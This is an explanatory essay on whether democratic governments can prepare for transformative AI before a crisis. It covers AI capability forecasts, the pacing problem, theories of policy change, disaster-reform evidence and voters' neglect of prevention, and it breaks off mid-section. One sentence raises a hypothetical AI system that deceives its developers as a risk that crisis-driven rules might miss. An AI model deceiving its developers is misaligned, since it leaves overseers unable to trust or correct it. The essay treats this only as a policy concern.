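# Can Democratic Politics Prepare for Transformative AI Before a Crisis Forces Action?

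## What would it mean to prepare for transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. No system has done this yet, but some researchers expect one to within years or a few decades. Many scholars of politics doubt that democracies can act before the effects are plain, because they think governments make large changes only after a disaster. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as preparing, which can include passing a statute early or hiring people who could write a good one later.

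### What "transformative" means

The definition of transformative AI goes back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), a post for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The definition is based on an AI's effects on society rather than its abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and superintelligence means an intellect far beyond human performance in nearly every field. An AI could transform society without being either. Karnofsky's example is a system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it does other tasks poorly.

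He also listed more specific conditions, any one of which would probably qualify:

- AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition;
- AI that could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or over half of world wages in 2016;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-based technology advanced enough to drive the transition itself.

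These definitions leave room for judgement. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) found the four definitions then in use somewhat ambiguous. Open Philanthropy reported that most people who encountered its definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" had made the comparison with the industrial revolution sound ordinary. The practical difficulty for a government is that it could confirm AI was transformative only once the transformation was under way.

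Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three moments in the development of an AI capability in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked. First, the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, products and workplaces come to rely on it. Later still, it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. Economic effects can come long after adoption. In American manufacturing, productivity gains trailed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades, though software spreads faster. Because a dangerous capability can do harm before anyone deploys it widely, Sarma and colleagues propose tying safety measures to what systems can do, and labour policy to what happens in the economy.

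### How near it may be

Much of the case for an early date for transformative AI rests on the "time horizon", a measure from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates how long a task must take people for the model's chance of success to be 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, not to how long the model can run unattended. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

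By November 2026 the usual figure was four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which drew on reporting by MIT Technology Review. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

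Researchers worry most about AI that speeds up AI research, a feedback loop they call recursive self-improvement. METR examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with much uncertainty. Outsiders cannot check these estimates, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

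In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It added that humans were still central to the work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used such company data to dispute the forecasts. On METR's benchmark, the best model of early 2026 reached 80% success on tasks of about four hours. On real work at the same reliability, Naam found task lengths of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable requests, and nine minutes at Google. He estimated that extrapolations from the benchmark overstated the OpenAI figure by a factor of 33. That gap is about five doublings, or only 20 months of progress at the faster pace. His argument depends more on his claim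 that performance on real work is growing far more slowly than the benchmark trend. If that continues, the gap will widen and the early dates will prove wrong.

Published forecasts vary widely, partly because the questions are worded differently. Sarma and colleagues report that users of the forecasting platform Metaculus expect AGI in about 2033, under fairly undemanding criteria. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) consider AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040, and possible earlier.

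METR's work at Anthropic moved several forecasters towards earlier dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of these revisions, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research during 2027 at somewhat under half. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also came to expect that automation sooner, but thought a runaway acceleration afterwards was "far from inevitable" because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold progress back. These forecasts don't settle the date, but they give governments reason to plan for transformative AI arriving within one or two parliamentary terms. Rachel Steratore, who co-wrote the RAND report, told Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) that now is the time to prepare.

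### Five forms of preparation

Preparation is anything a society does before a harm occurs that improves its later response. A society can prepare by gathering knowledge, building capacity, granting legal authority, making rules or reaching public agreement. A country may have made good progress on one of these and almost none on another.

Knowledge means information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, evaluates advanced models before release and shares results with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

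Capacity is the people, money and equipment needed to turn information into decisions. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, reports that the British institute has roughly ten times the funding of the American centre, and that two successive British governments made hiring researchers from leading AI companies a performance target. Both the United States and the EU struggle to recruit such researchers, partly because private employers can pay many times a government salary.

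Legal authority is the power to act, and an American case shows that it can fail separately from the other parts of preparation. The Biden administration proposed that companies building the most advanced systems report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The companies did not object to the basic idea, and the burden was light, since about five firms would each have sent an email every few months. But the proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial mobilisation, and some conservatives disputed that legal basis. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

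Rules set out what companies must or must not do. For example, California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to publish their policies for dealing with catastrophic risks.

Public agreement is harder to identify, since it means people accepting in advance what a government may do and who should bear the cost. One way to seek it is a citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence, discuss a question and make recommendations. Ireland convened one on abortion law before its 2018 referendum.

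Negele and colleagues, who judged Europe underprepared for AGI, used a different list: Europe's awareness of AI progress, its competitive position and the robustness of its policies. Their list includes economic strength, which matters for a country's influence but does not make its government ready to act, and it has no heading for public agreement.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of a technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Suppose that a legislature takes three years to pass a law, a little less than the EU needed for its AI Act according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*. Suppose also that the length of task an AI can complete keeps doubling at a constant rate. Over 36 months it grows by a factor of

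2^(36 ÷ doubling time in months).

If the best model could handle one-hour tasks when a bill was introduced, and that task length doubled every seven months, the best model would handle tasks of about 35 hours when the bill became law three years later. That is most of a working week. If the task length doubled every four months, it would reach 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

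The calculation holds only if the trend does, and the upper part of the trend is hard to measure. In May 2026, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. In the example, the faster path passes that limit after only 16 months. When METR (2026) released its January 2026 task set, it reported that just 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for errors in those human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

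A 512-fold increase in task length does not mean a 512-fold increase in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold steps. Time horizons also differ widely between kinds of work. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gave figures 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight.

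These corrections make the problem smaller but do not eliminate it. A 60% reduction would set the trend back by five to nine months, depending on the doubling time. If progress slowed to one doubling every 14 months, half the slower rate above, task length would still grow about sixfold in the time the bill took to pass.

A law can also fall behind once its text is fixed. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Winter and Bullock argue that if he had signed it, the threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months, because the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose final base training run had apparently cost under $6 million. Changing the figure would have required a new bill. Institutions are also slow to build, however the law is worded, because recruiting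 experts and setting up secure testing takes years.

### Acting early and acting late

Starting sooner does not by itself solve this. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, before its effects are known. By the time they are known, firms, workers and customers have come to depend on it, which makes it hard to change. The Centre for Future Generations argues that the EU's AI Act took too long while the technology advanced, but also that the EU's efforts so far, including the Act, risk being premature and could lock institutions into a course that does not fit how AI develops.

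Rapid progress worsens the Collingridge dilemma by giving officials less time to learn a technology's effects before it becomes entrenched. Better knowledge helps officials understand those effects sooner, while capacity and legal authority make late changes faster and less expensive. Of these forms of preparation, rules written early carry the greatest risk of error, unless someone has the power to revise them.

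Political scientists use two terms to describe how opportunities for change may arise. A focusing event is a sudden, harmful or alarming event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time. A policy window is a short period when change is possible because a problem, an available solution and political willingness coincide.

People who take transformative AI seriously disagree about how to prepare for it. Some want binding rules now, such as a licensing system that would permit only systems already proven safe. Others, including Winter and Bullock, would avoid heavy regulation for now and build the capacity to regulate later. A third group expects that only a crisis will make large changes possible, and would draft laws and procedures in advance.

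Others argue that early government action does more harm than good. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer favours "permissionless innovation", in which the state enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. Supporters can point to nuclear power, which strict regulation arguably kept too expensive to compete, so that people died from air pollution it could have prevented. Winter and Bullock accept much of that history, but reply that hardly anyone would leave the private ownership of nuclear weapons unregulated. They suspect that confidence in a hands-off policy usually rests on an unstated doubt that AI will become that powerful. The disagreement is therefore partly about forecasts, although someone who expects transformative AI soon could still believe that officials would handle it badly.

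## Do governments act only after a crisis?

People who expect only a crisis to move governments on AI are applying a general theory of politics to one technology. The theory starts from the limits on officials' attention. A legislature sits for a limited number of days, a minister can read only so many briefings, and thousands of problems compete for that time. Officials deal with the few that seem urgent and leave the rest to routine, which usually means last year's policy with small adjustments. A problem left to routine can grow for years, so when officials finally turn to it, they have to make up for the delay and may do too much at once.

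### Problems, solutions and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how a neglected problem gets to the top of the government's agenda. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed people in and around the US federal government about health and transport policy. He described three "streams" that run largely separately. In the problem stream, officials learn of problems through statistics, complaints or disasters. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups work out proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them. The political stream consists of elections, changes of government, shifts in the national mood and pressure from organised groups.

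Major change becomes likely when the three streams meet in a policy window, but someone has to join them. Kingdon called these people "policy entrepreneurs". They keep a proposal ready and attach it to whichever problem has caught the government's attention. If no workable proposal exists, the window closes with nothing done.

A disaster can open a policy window, but so can a new government with different priorities. Some windows also open on a schedule, for instance when a law expires and the legislature has to renew it. In Kingdon's theory, crises are therefore important but not necessary.

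American drug regulation shows how work done before a crisis can shape the response to it. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine called elixir sulfanilamide had killed about 100 people, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. It strengthened the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States. The problem with thalidomide was safety, but the new law also required proof that drugs worked. *Reputation and Power* (2010), Daniel Carpenter's history of the Food and Drug Administration, traces how the agency's scientific case for a stricter system had developed between the two laws. The disaster made reform urgent, but much of what Congress adopted came from that earlier work.

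### Long stability and sudden jumps

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that policy on most issues barely changes for long periods and then changes sharply, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. In the stable periods, a small group of officials, legislators and companies controls an issue, and outsiders have little reason to interfere while the public views it favourably. Once that support weakens, another committee, court or agency can get involved. Its involvement attracts more criticism, which draws in more institutions, until a new arrangement takes hold.

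Epp and Baumgartner (2014), in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, examined press coverage of pesticides as one of their cases. On average, 93% of it was favourable before 1957 and 29% afterwards. This shift came before *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's famous book on the damage pesticides do, which appeared in 1962. In their account, opinion changed sharply because people had gradually realised since the mid-1950s that pesticides kill much more than insects, not because of one catastrophe.

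Case histories can mislead because researchers may choose the issues that happened to jump. Jones and Baumgartner later divided the whole US federal budget into about 60 spending categories and calculated the yearly percentage change in each, after inflation. They reasoned that a government responds to many separate influences, and that the sum of many independent influences tends towards a normal distribution, or bell curve. If officials responded to problems in proportion to their size, budget changes should follow that curve too.

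Baumgartner (2012), in *Discrediting the Status Quo*, examined almost 4,000 annual budget changes between 1947 and 2008. The great majority fell between a 5% cut and a 15% increase. Moderate changes were rare, but there was a long tail of very large increases that extended beyond 150%.

A statistic called L-kurtosis measures how far a distribution has this shape. Suppose you draw four budget changes at random, many times over, and each time arrange them from smallest to largest as x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄. L-kurtosis is the average of

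(x₄ − x₁) − 3(x₃ − x₂)

divided by twice the average gap between two changes drawn at random. It is large when the two middle values usually lie close together and the outer two lie far apart. Evenly spread values give zero, a bell curve gives 0.123, and the maximum is 1. For 3,581 changes between 1947 and 2009, Baumgartner and Epp (2013), in *Explaining Punctuations*, obtained 0.571.

This is strong evidence that spending changes unevenly, but much weaker evidence that crises are the reason. Baumgartner and Epp classed the largest 5% of increases and the largest 5% of cuts as jumps, 360 in all, and looked for what they had in common. New presidents made no difference, since jumps made up about 10% of changes both in a president's first budget year and in later years. That fits poorly with the idea that elections open policy windows, although a new government can change many laws without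 changing spending.

The type of spending mattered more. Disaster relief and insurance had 26 jumps, as many as any other category, while Social Security, the public pension system, had none. This is partly because hurricane damage varies far more from year to year than the number of pensioners does, so disaster relief spending would jump even under a perfectly attentive government. Of the 26 jumps, 15 were cuts. Funding rose after a disaster and then fell again, which is normal for relief but does little to prevent the next disaster.

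Epp and Baumgartner looked across the budget, using a broader definition of a jump, and found that 49% of jumps lost at least a tenth of their size within a year and 28% lost at least half. Some jumps lasted, but the one in space flight spending did not. Spending soared for the Apollo missions, fell after the moon landings and never returned to its peak. No catastrophe had preceded Apollo, though Soviet successes in space had alarmed Washington.

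Large changes can also build up without a jump. Medicare, the American health programme for older people, cost about $19 billion in 1967 and almost $500 billion in 2014, adjusted for inflation, yet Baumgartner and Epp count only one jump in its spending up to 2009. Growth of 15% a year stays within the crowded centre of the distribution, but it doubles a budget in five years. An agency that tests AI models could grow considerably in the same way if it started early enough.

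Baumgartner thinks a large change becomes likely when the existing policy has lost its defenders and a credible replacement has gained support. He puts less weight on crises, which are one way to discredit a policy. He expects only minor adjustments when officials can still show that the policy works tolerably well or when there is no accepted alternative.

### Which events change policy

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared American earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to study why some disasters lead to new laws and others have little effect. He defines a focusing event as one that is rare and harms a particular place or group of people. The public also learns of it as soon as officials do, so officials cannot quietly define the problem first. Slow harms such as air pollution rarely meet these conditions, even when they kill far more people.

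Birkland also found that an event has the most effect where people are ready to use it. In the United States, a community of scientists and engineers wanted better earthquake research and safer buildings, and after an earthquake they talked to Congress about prevention. There was no comparable community for hurricanes at the time, and after a hurricane Congress talked mainly about relief. Congress had been deadlocked for more than a decade over who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

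The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was harder to interpret. Opponents of nuclear power saw it as proof of the danger, while supporters pointed out that little radiation had escaped and that the plant's defences had therefore worked. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) describe the same difficulty more generally. Public attention often surges after a disaster, but what follows depends on how polarised the issue already is, how well the competing groups organise and whose account of the event prevails.

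A warning shot from AI, an incident that reveals a serious danger without causing a catastrophe, could easily be disputed as Three Mile Island was, with one side pointing to the danger and the other to its containment. Some effects of transformative AI might be too gradual to produce any single event that alerts the public and the government. For example, companies and ministries might hand over more decisions to AI systems each year, or gradually hire fewer people.

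### Organised interests and vetoes

Even when a problem gets attention, governments may not act on it, because somebody usually benefits from the existing policy. A company facing a new safety rule can estimate what it will pay, while the people the rule would save from an accident do not know who they are. Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with much at stake tends to organise more easily than a large one whose members each have only a little to gain.

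Organised opponents can stop a proposal without a majority if they control a single veto point, such as a committee, a second chamber, a court or a president's desk. Suppose a bill must pass five of these and has a 70% chance at each, independently of the others. Its chance of becoming law is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If a disaster makes obstruction embarrassing and raises the chance at each point to 90%, the bill's overall chance rises to about 59%. Real decisions are not independent, but the example shows how a modest change in pressure at every stage can greatly alter the outcome.

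Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) found in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* that resistance to change increased at the later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. A subject can therefore receive plenty of attention while the law on it does not change.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a research paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, applies similar reasoning to international rules for AI. It argues that binding rules are close to impossible at present, however well diplomats design their summits, because the main parties do not want them. The United States hosts many of the leading companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little from a treaty that restrains them. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' models.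 Each country also fears that the other will gain a decisive advantage. Smaller powers depend on American or Chinese technology and care more about keeping access to it than about restricting it.

International bodies have little power to enforce anything, and companies hold most of the information regulators need. Wilkinson and colleagues also describe companies and governments working against stricter rules. France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, weakened the EU AI Act's requirements for the general-purpose models on which other products are built. The digital industry's reported spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025. Governments also disagree on the basic facts about AI's risks, which makes negotiation difficult.

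They think rapid progress may become possible only once the consequences of inaction are too severe for governments and companies to ignore. A serious crisis would leave less time for decisions, weaken the vetoes and make coordination look like the solution. They do not consider a crisis desirable and warn that it might produce bad rules or none.

The description of the deadlock is persuasive, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues examined three past crises in detail, in finance, cybersecurity and public health. Such cases can show how governments behave after a crisis, but not that they would have failed to agree without one. The argument is also hard to disprove unless somebody specifies in advance how much harm from inaction would be too much, since any later agreement could be taken as a sign that the harm had become great enough.

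A crisis also would not always weaken the rivalry that causes the deadlock. If an AI system damaged American infrastructure and the United States suspected China, the two governments might well cooperate less. The argument also applies only to binding international rules. A parliament does not need China's consent to hire model evaluators or require companies to report accidents.

### Do worse disasters bring better policy?

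Natural hazards allow a more systematic test because floods, storms and earthquakes are common enough to compare across countries. In 2005, governments adopted the Hyogo Framework for Action, a UN programme for reducing disaster losses that asked them to report on their own progress. Nohrstedt and colleagues used those reports to test what they call the "disaster-reform hypothesis", the idea that more frequent or more severe disasters lead to better policy.

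Governments rated themselves from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement) on 22 activities, which included early-warning systems, emergency plans and public education. There were four reporting cycles between 2007 and 2015. For each of 85 countries, the researchers calculated

policy change = average score in 2011–2015 − average score in 2007–2011.

They then measured how bad each country's disasters had been from 2007 to 2011, using the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. They divided each figure by the country's own long-term average, because an event that is exceptional in one country may be routine in another. A result of 2 for deaths means that disasters killed twice as many people a year as was normal in that country. They used data on 10,976 events between 1970 and 2011, most of them to establish the long-term averages.

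Nohrstedt and colleagues found no general association between disasters and improved policy. Where they did find a relationship, it was weak and usually negative, meaning that countries with unusually bad disasters reported slightly less improvement than others. The result held for rich and poor countries and for different types of hazard.

Individual countries varied widely. Chile's economic losses were about 5.5 times its 30-year average, and its policy score rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest improvement in the study. Japan's losses were 3.4 times its average, in a period that included the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, and it reported no change in its score. Swaziland (now Eswatini) improved the most, by 1.55 points, and disasters there had affected fewer people than usual.

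The measure has a serious weakness because governments scored themselves. Officials may have understood the scale differently, and some may have scored their own governments too generously. The researchers reply that governments had little reason to inflate their scores, since no money or penalty depended on them. They also compared the reports of Swaziland and Chile with independent accounts. But those countries reported the most change, so checking them could reveal exaggeration but could not identify a country that had changed a great deal and reported nothing.

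The study may also have missed some reforms because it counts disasters from 2007 to 2011, the same years that provide the starting score. If a government suffered a flood in 2008 and reformed its policy in 2009, the reform would raise its starting score and make its later improvement look smaller.

A disaster may also change policy in areas the scores do not cover. In Uppsala University's press release on the study, *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected*, Nohrstedt points out that the 2011 tsunami led Japan to reduce its dependence on nuclear power after the accident at Fukushima. This was a considerable change in energy policy, although Japan appears in the data as an example of no change.

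The study is also limited because it left out nine countries that had no recorded disaster between 2007 and 2011. The remaining 85 all had at least one, so the study tests whether more or worse disasters bring more reform, not whether reform happens without any disaster. Even so, if disasters were a strong and general cause of reform, the study would probably have found some sign of it using four measures of disaster and four baselines.

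### What cities do afterwards

The same research group then studied local government in *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022). The study compared 673 disasters with 3,604 adaptation measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019 to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data. For each measure, it considered disasters from the previous five years.

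The number of deaths in a disaster had almost no effect on what cities did afterwards. Economic losses did have an effect, but mainly in countries with stable politics and a merit-based civil service. There, cities that suffered larger losses took more measures against the type of disaster that had just occurred and did more general preparation, such as evacuation planning. The researchers suspect that wealth explains part of this, since rich countries lose more money in a disaster and also have more capable governments. They also suggest that heavy losses may mobilise powerful economic interests, while groups representing victims have less influence. If so, the organised interests that normally resist change sometimes demand it after a disaster.

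Almost half of the measures (1,691) dealt with a type of hazard that had recently struck the region. Only 624 dealt with other hazards, and cities in regions with frequent disasters took fewer of these. The classification may partly explain this, because a region that has recently had floods, storms and fires has few "other" hazards left. Cities were also more likely to act after recent disasters than after earlier ones, which suggests that the opportunity to act fades with time.

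The data are limited because most of the cities are in richer countries, the cities reported their own measures, and the records do not show when a city first adopted each one. With that caution, the pattern suggests that a government that waited for an AI disaster might prepare mainly for another of the same kind. Rules written after a cyberattack, for example, might do little about a system that deceived its developers.

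### Necessary, sufficient or helpful?

Discussions of crisis and reform often run three claims together:

- Crises are necessary: governments make no large change without one.
- Crises are sufficient: a severe enough crisis will bring about a large change.
- Crises are helpful: they raise the chance of change, which may also come without them or fail to come despite them.

The claim that crises are sufficient has the least support. In the study of 85 countries, many that had far worse disasters than usual reported little or no improvement. About half of the large budget jumps partly reversed within a year. After a disaster, leaders may defend existing policy to avoid blame, spend the available money on rebuilding, or rush through measures for show.

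The claim that crises are necessary also fails as a general rule. About three-quarters of the 85 countries reported better policies over the period, and the worst-hit countries did not tend to improve most. Attitudes to pesticides changed through gradual learning, and Medicare grew steadily into an enormous program.

Perhaps large changes usually need a crisis somewhere, if not at home. This more limited claim is harder to dismiss. Congress, for example, learned from the thalidomide disaster abroad. Governments adopted the Hyogo Framework only weeks after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 had killed more than 200,000 people, although they had planned the conference before it. The case is stronger still where powerful companies and rival states all resist a rule, as Wilkinson and colleagues say they do with binding AI agreements. Their prediction is reasonable, but no study in this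 section tests that situation directly.

The evidence best supports the claim that crises help governments act under some conditions. An event can create an opportunity to change policy, as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill did, but the average effect across many countries and cities is small or absent. The effect seems to depend on whether specialists have proposals ready, whether the harm is visible and undisputed, and whether the government can act before attention fades. People can work on most of these conditions before a crisis.

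The historical record gives little support to the idea that governments act only after a crisis, which would leave little point in pressing for AI legislation now. It also gives little support to the idea that a crisis is enough to make them act, which would leave little need to prepare for the aftermath. There is more reason to pursue the changes that ordinary politics allows, such as larger budgets for testing and clearer reporting duties, and to have stronger proposals ready in case an opportunity to pass them arises.

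### Is waiting peculiar to democracies?

Budget evidence from Brazil, which had a military government from 1964 to 1985, suggests that authoritarian governments are no better placed than democracies to act early, even though democracies have many veto points and must persuade voters. Rey, Epp and Baumgartner (2015), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil*, found that the pattern of long stability and sudden jumps in the budget became modestly weaker after the return to democracy. They attribute this to a democracy's greater ability to process information and its wider range of priorities. An authoritarian ruler may learn of a problem later when officials are afraid to report it and newspapers are not allowed to.

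Brazil is only one country, and hyperinflation around the time of its transition makes real spending difficult to measure. The disaster reports show a different pattern. Nohrstedt and colleagues name the Philippines, Guinea-Bissau and Burundi among the countries that reported relatively large improvements, and all three scored fairly low on political rights and civil liberties. The researchers suggest that foreign donors and non-governmental organisations may push through reforms in such countries when domestic institutions would not. Governments facing little scrutiny at home may also have rated themselves more generously.

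These findings give no good reason to think that only democracies wait for a crisis before acting. Officials in every kind of state have limited attention, and powerful groups defend existing arrangements under dictators too. But democratic leaders may have an added incentive to wait if voters reward them more for providing relief after a disaster than for preventing it.

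## Do voters reward preparation?

Prevention, meaning spending before a disaster to reduce its harm, usually gives an elected leader nothing to show voters at the next election. If a flood has a 5% chance of happening in any given year, the chance of no flood during a four-year term is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If flood defences cost $20 million and would prevent $300 million of damage in a flood, they save an average of $15 million a year, or $60 million a term, which is three times their cost. But in about four terms out of five, voters see the spending and no flood. When a flood does come, they still can't see the damage that the defences prevented.

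Relief spending, which compensates people after they are harmed, is much easier to notice than spending on preparation. A farmer who is paid for a ruined crop notices the money and has a fair idea who sent it.

### Votes for relief, none for prevention

The best-known evidence that voters treat disaster relief and preparedness differently comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, *American Political Science Review*, 2009). Healy and Malhotra combined data on election results, federal spending and disaster damage for more than 3,000 American counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They counted programmes such as crop compensation as relief, and programmes such as flood control and hurricane planning as preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on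 preparedness, in 2008 prices.

They then estimated an equation that in simplified form is

vote share of the president's party = a × relief + b × preparedness + c × damage + d × previous vote share + county effect + year effect.

Relief and preparedness spending are each measured as the logarithm of one plus dollars per person over the three years before the election. The county effect controls for whatever stays constant about a county, and the year effect controls for national swings. The regression therefore tests whether the president's party did unusually well in a county when that county had received unusually large sums.

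Voters rewarded relief spending. The estimate of *a* was 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The estimate of *b*, for preparedness spending, was −0.136 and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Relief spending won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it went to shared purposes such as clearing debris. This suggests that voters respond more to private benefits than to public goods. But the data cannot show whether voters would reward prevention that came as a private benefit, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals.

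Forgetfulness doesn't explain the pattern. Relief in the last year before an election had a similar effect on votes to relief over three years, but it should have had a larger one if voters remembered only recent events. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than longer ones, so presidents did not miss out on votes just because a successor got the credit. Healy and Malhotra still call voters myopic, meaning unwilling to pay for preparedness before a disaster has happened.

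A less damning explanation is that few voters knew about the spending. In the three years before the 2000 election, preparedness spending came to $1.59 a person, compared with $34.50 for relief. Healy and Malhotra looked for signs that voters noticed the larger projects and found none, but they had no measure of media coverage.

### How much prevention saves

Voters' indifference to prevention does more harm if prevention works. To test whether it does, Healy and Malhotra compared disaster damage in each county with the county's preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles, controlling for relief spending and earlier damage. They estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%.

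Damage across the country averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so a reduction of 0.105% is worth about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% more costs $6.7 million. That works out to $7.37 of damage averted for each extra dollar, within a single election cycle.

Flood defences last longer than that, but they wear out, and money spent on them could have earned a return elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra assumed an interest rate of 4% a year and depreciation of 6% a year, which come to 17% and 26% over four years. The value of all future savings is then

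$7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1), or about $15.

The $15 figure is uncertain, though other writers often repeat it without saying so. The standard error of the 0.105 estimate implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27. Even the bottom of that range would make prevention a good investment. The figure is also an average over past projects, and the next project may be worth less if governments have already built the most useful ones. But it counts only property and crops, not lives.

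### Exceptions and a French test

Some voters supported prevention after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. Experts had already called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved Proposition 1E, which raised $4.1 billion for flood control. The official argument for the measure cited Katrina. Voters in Los Angeles County also supported the measure, although most of the work was far away.

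Concern about hurricane protection may not have lasted, even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The first question allowed two answers and the second apparently only one, so the real drop was probably smaller than 28 percentage points.

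Healy and Malhotra also found tentative evidence that governments can make prevention visible without a disaster. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats' vote share changed by 1.9% more in their favour in those communities' counties than elsewhere. The communities were not chosen at random, so the programme may not have been the cause.

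Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied French municipalities where the mayor sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Natural disasters reduced mayors' chances of winning. Voters rewarded mayors for investment spending and lower debt but not for prevention plans, even though these plans significantly limited the damage that disasters did to municipal budgets. Morvan and Paty conclude that voters are myopic. Their result makes it harder to dismiss the American finding as a peculiarity of presidential elections, but we can't tell from election results alone why voters didn't reward prevention.

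### Doubt rather than impatience

A patient and well-informed voter might have good reason to distrust prevention. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which fully rational voters know that incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters, yet re-elect them at very high rates. As Hartmann (2023) explains in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, voters in the model can see what the government spent and whether a disaster happened, but they do not know how likely the disaster was or whether a politician is corrupt and would profit from prevention contracts.

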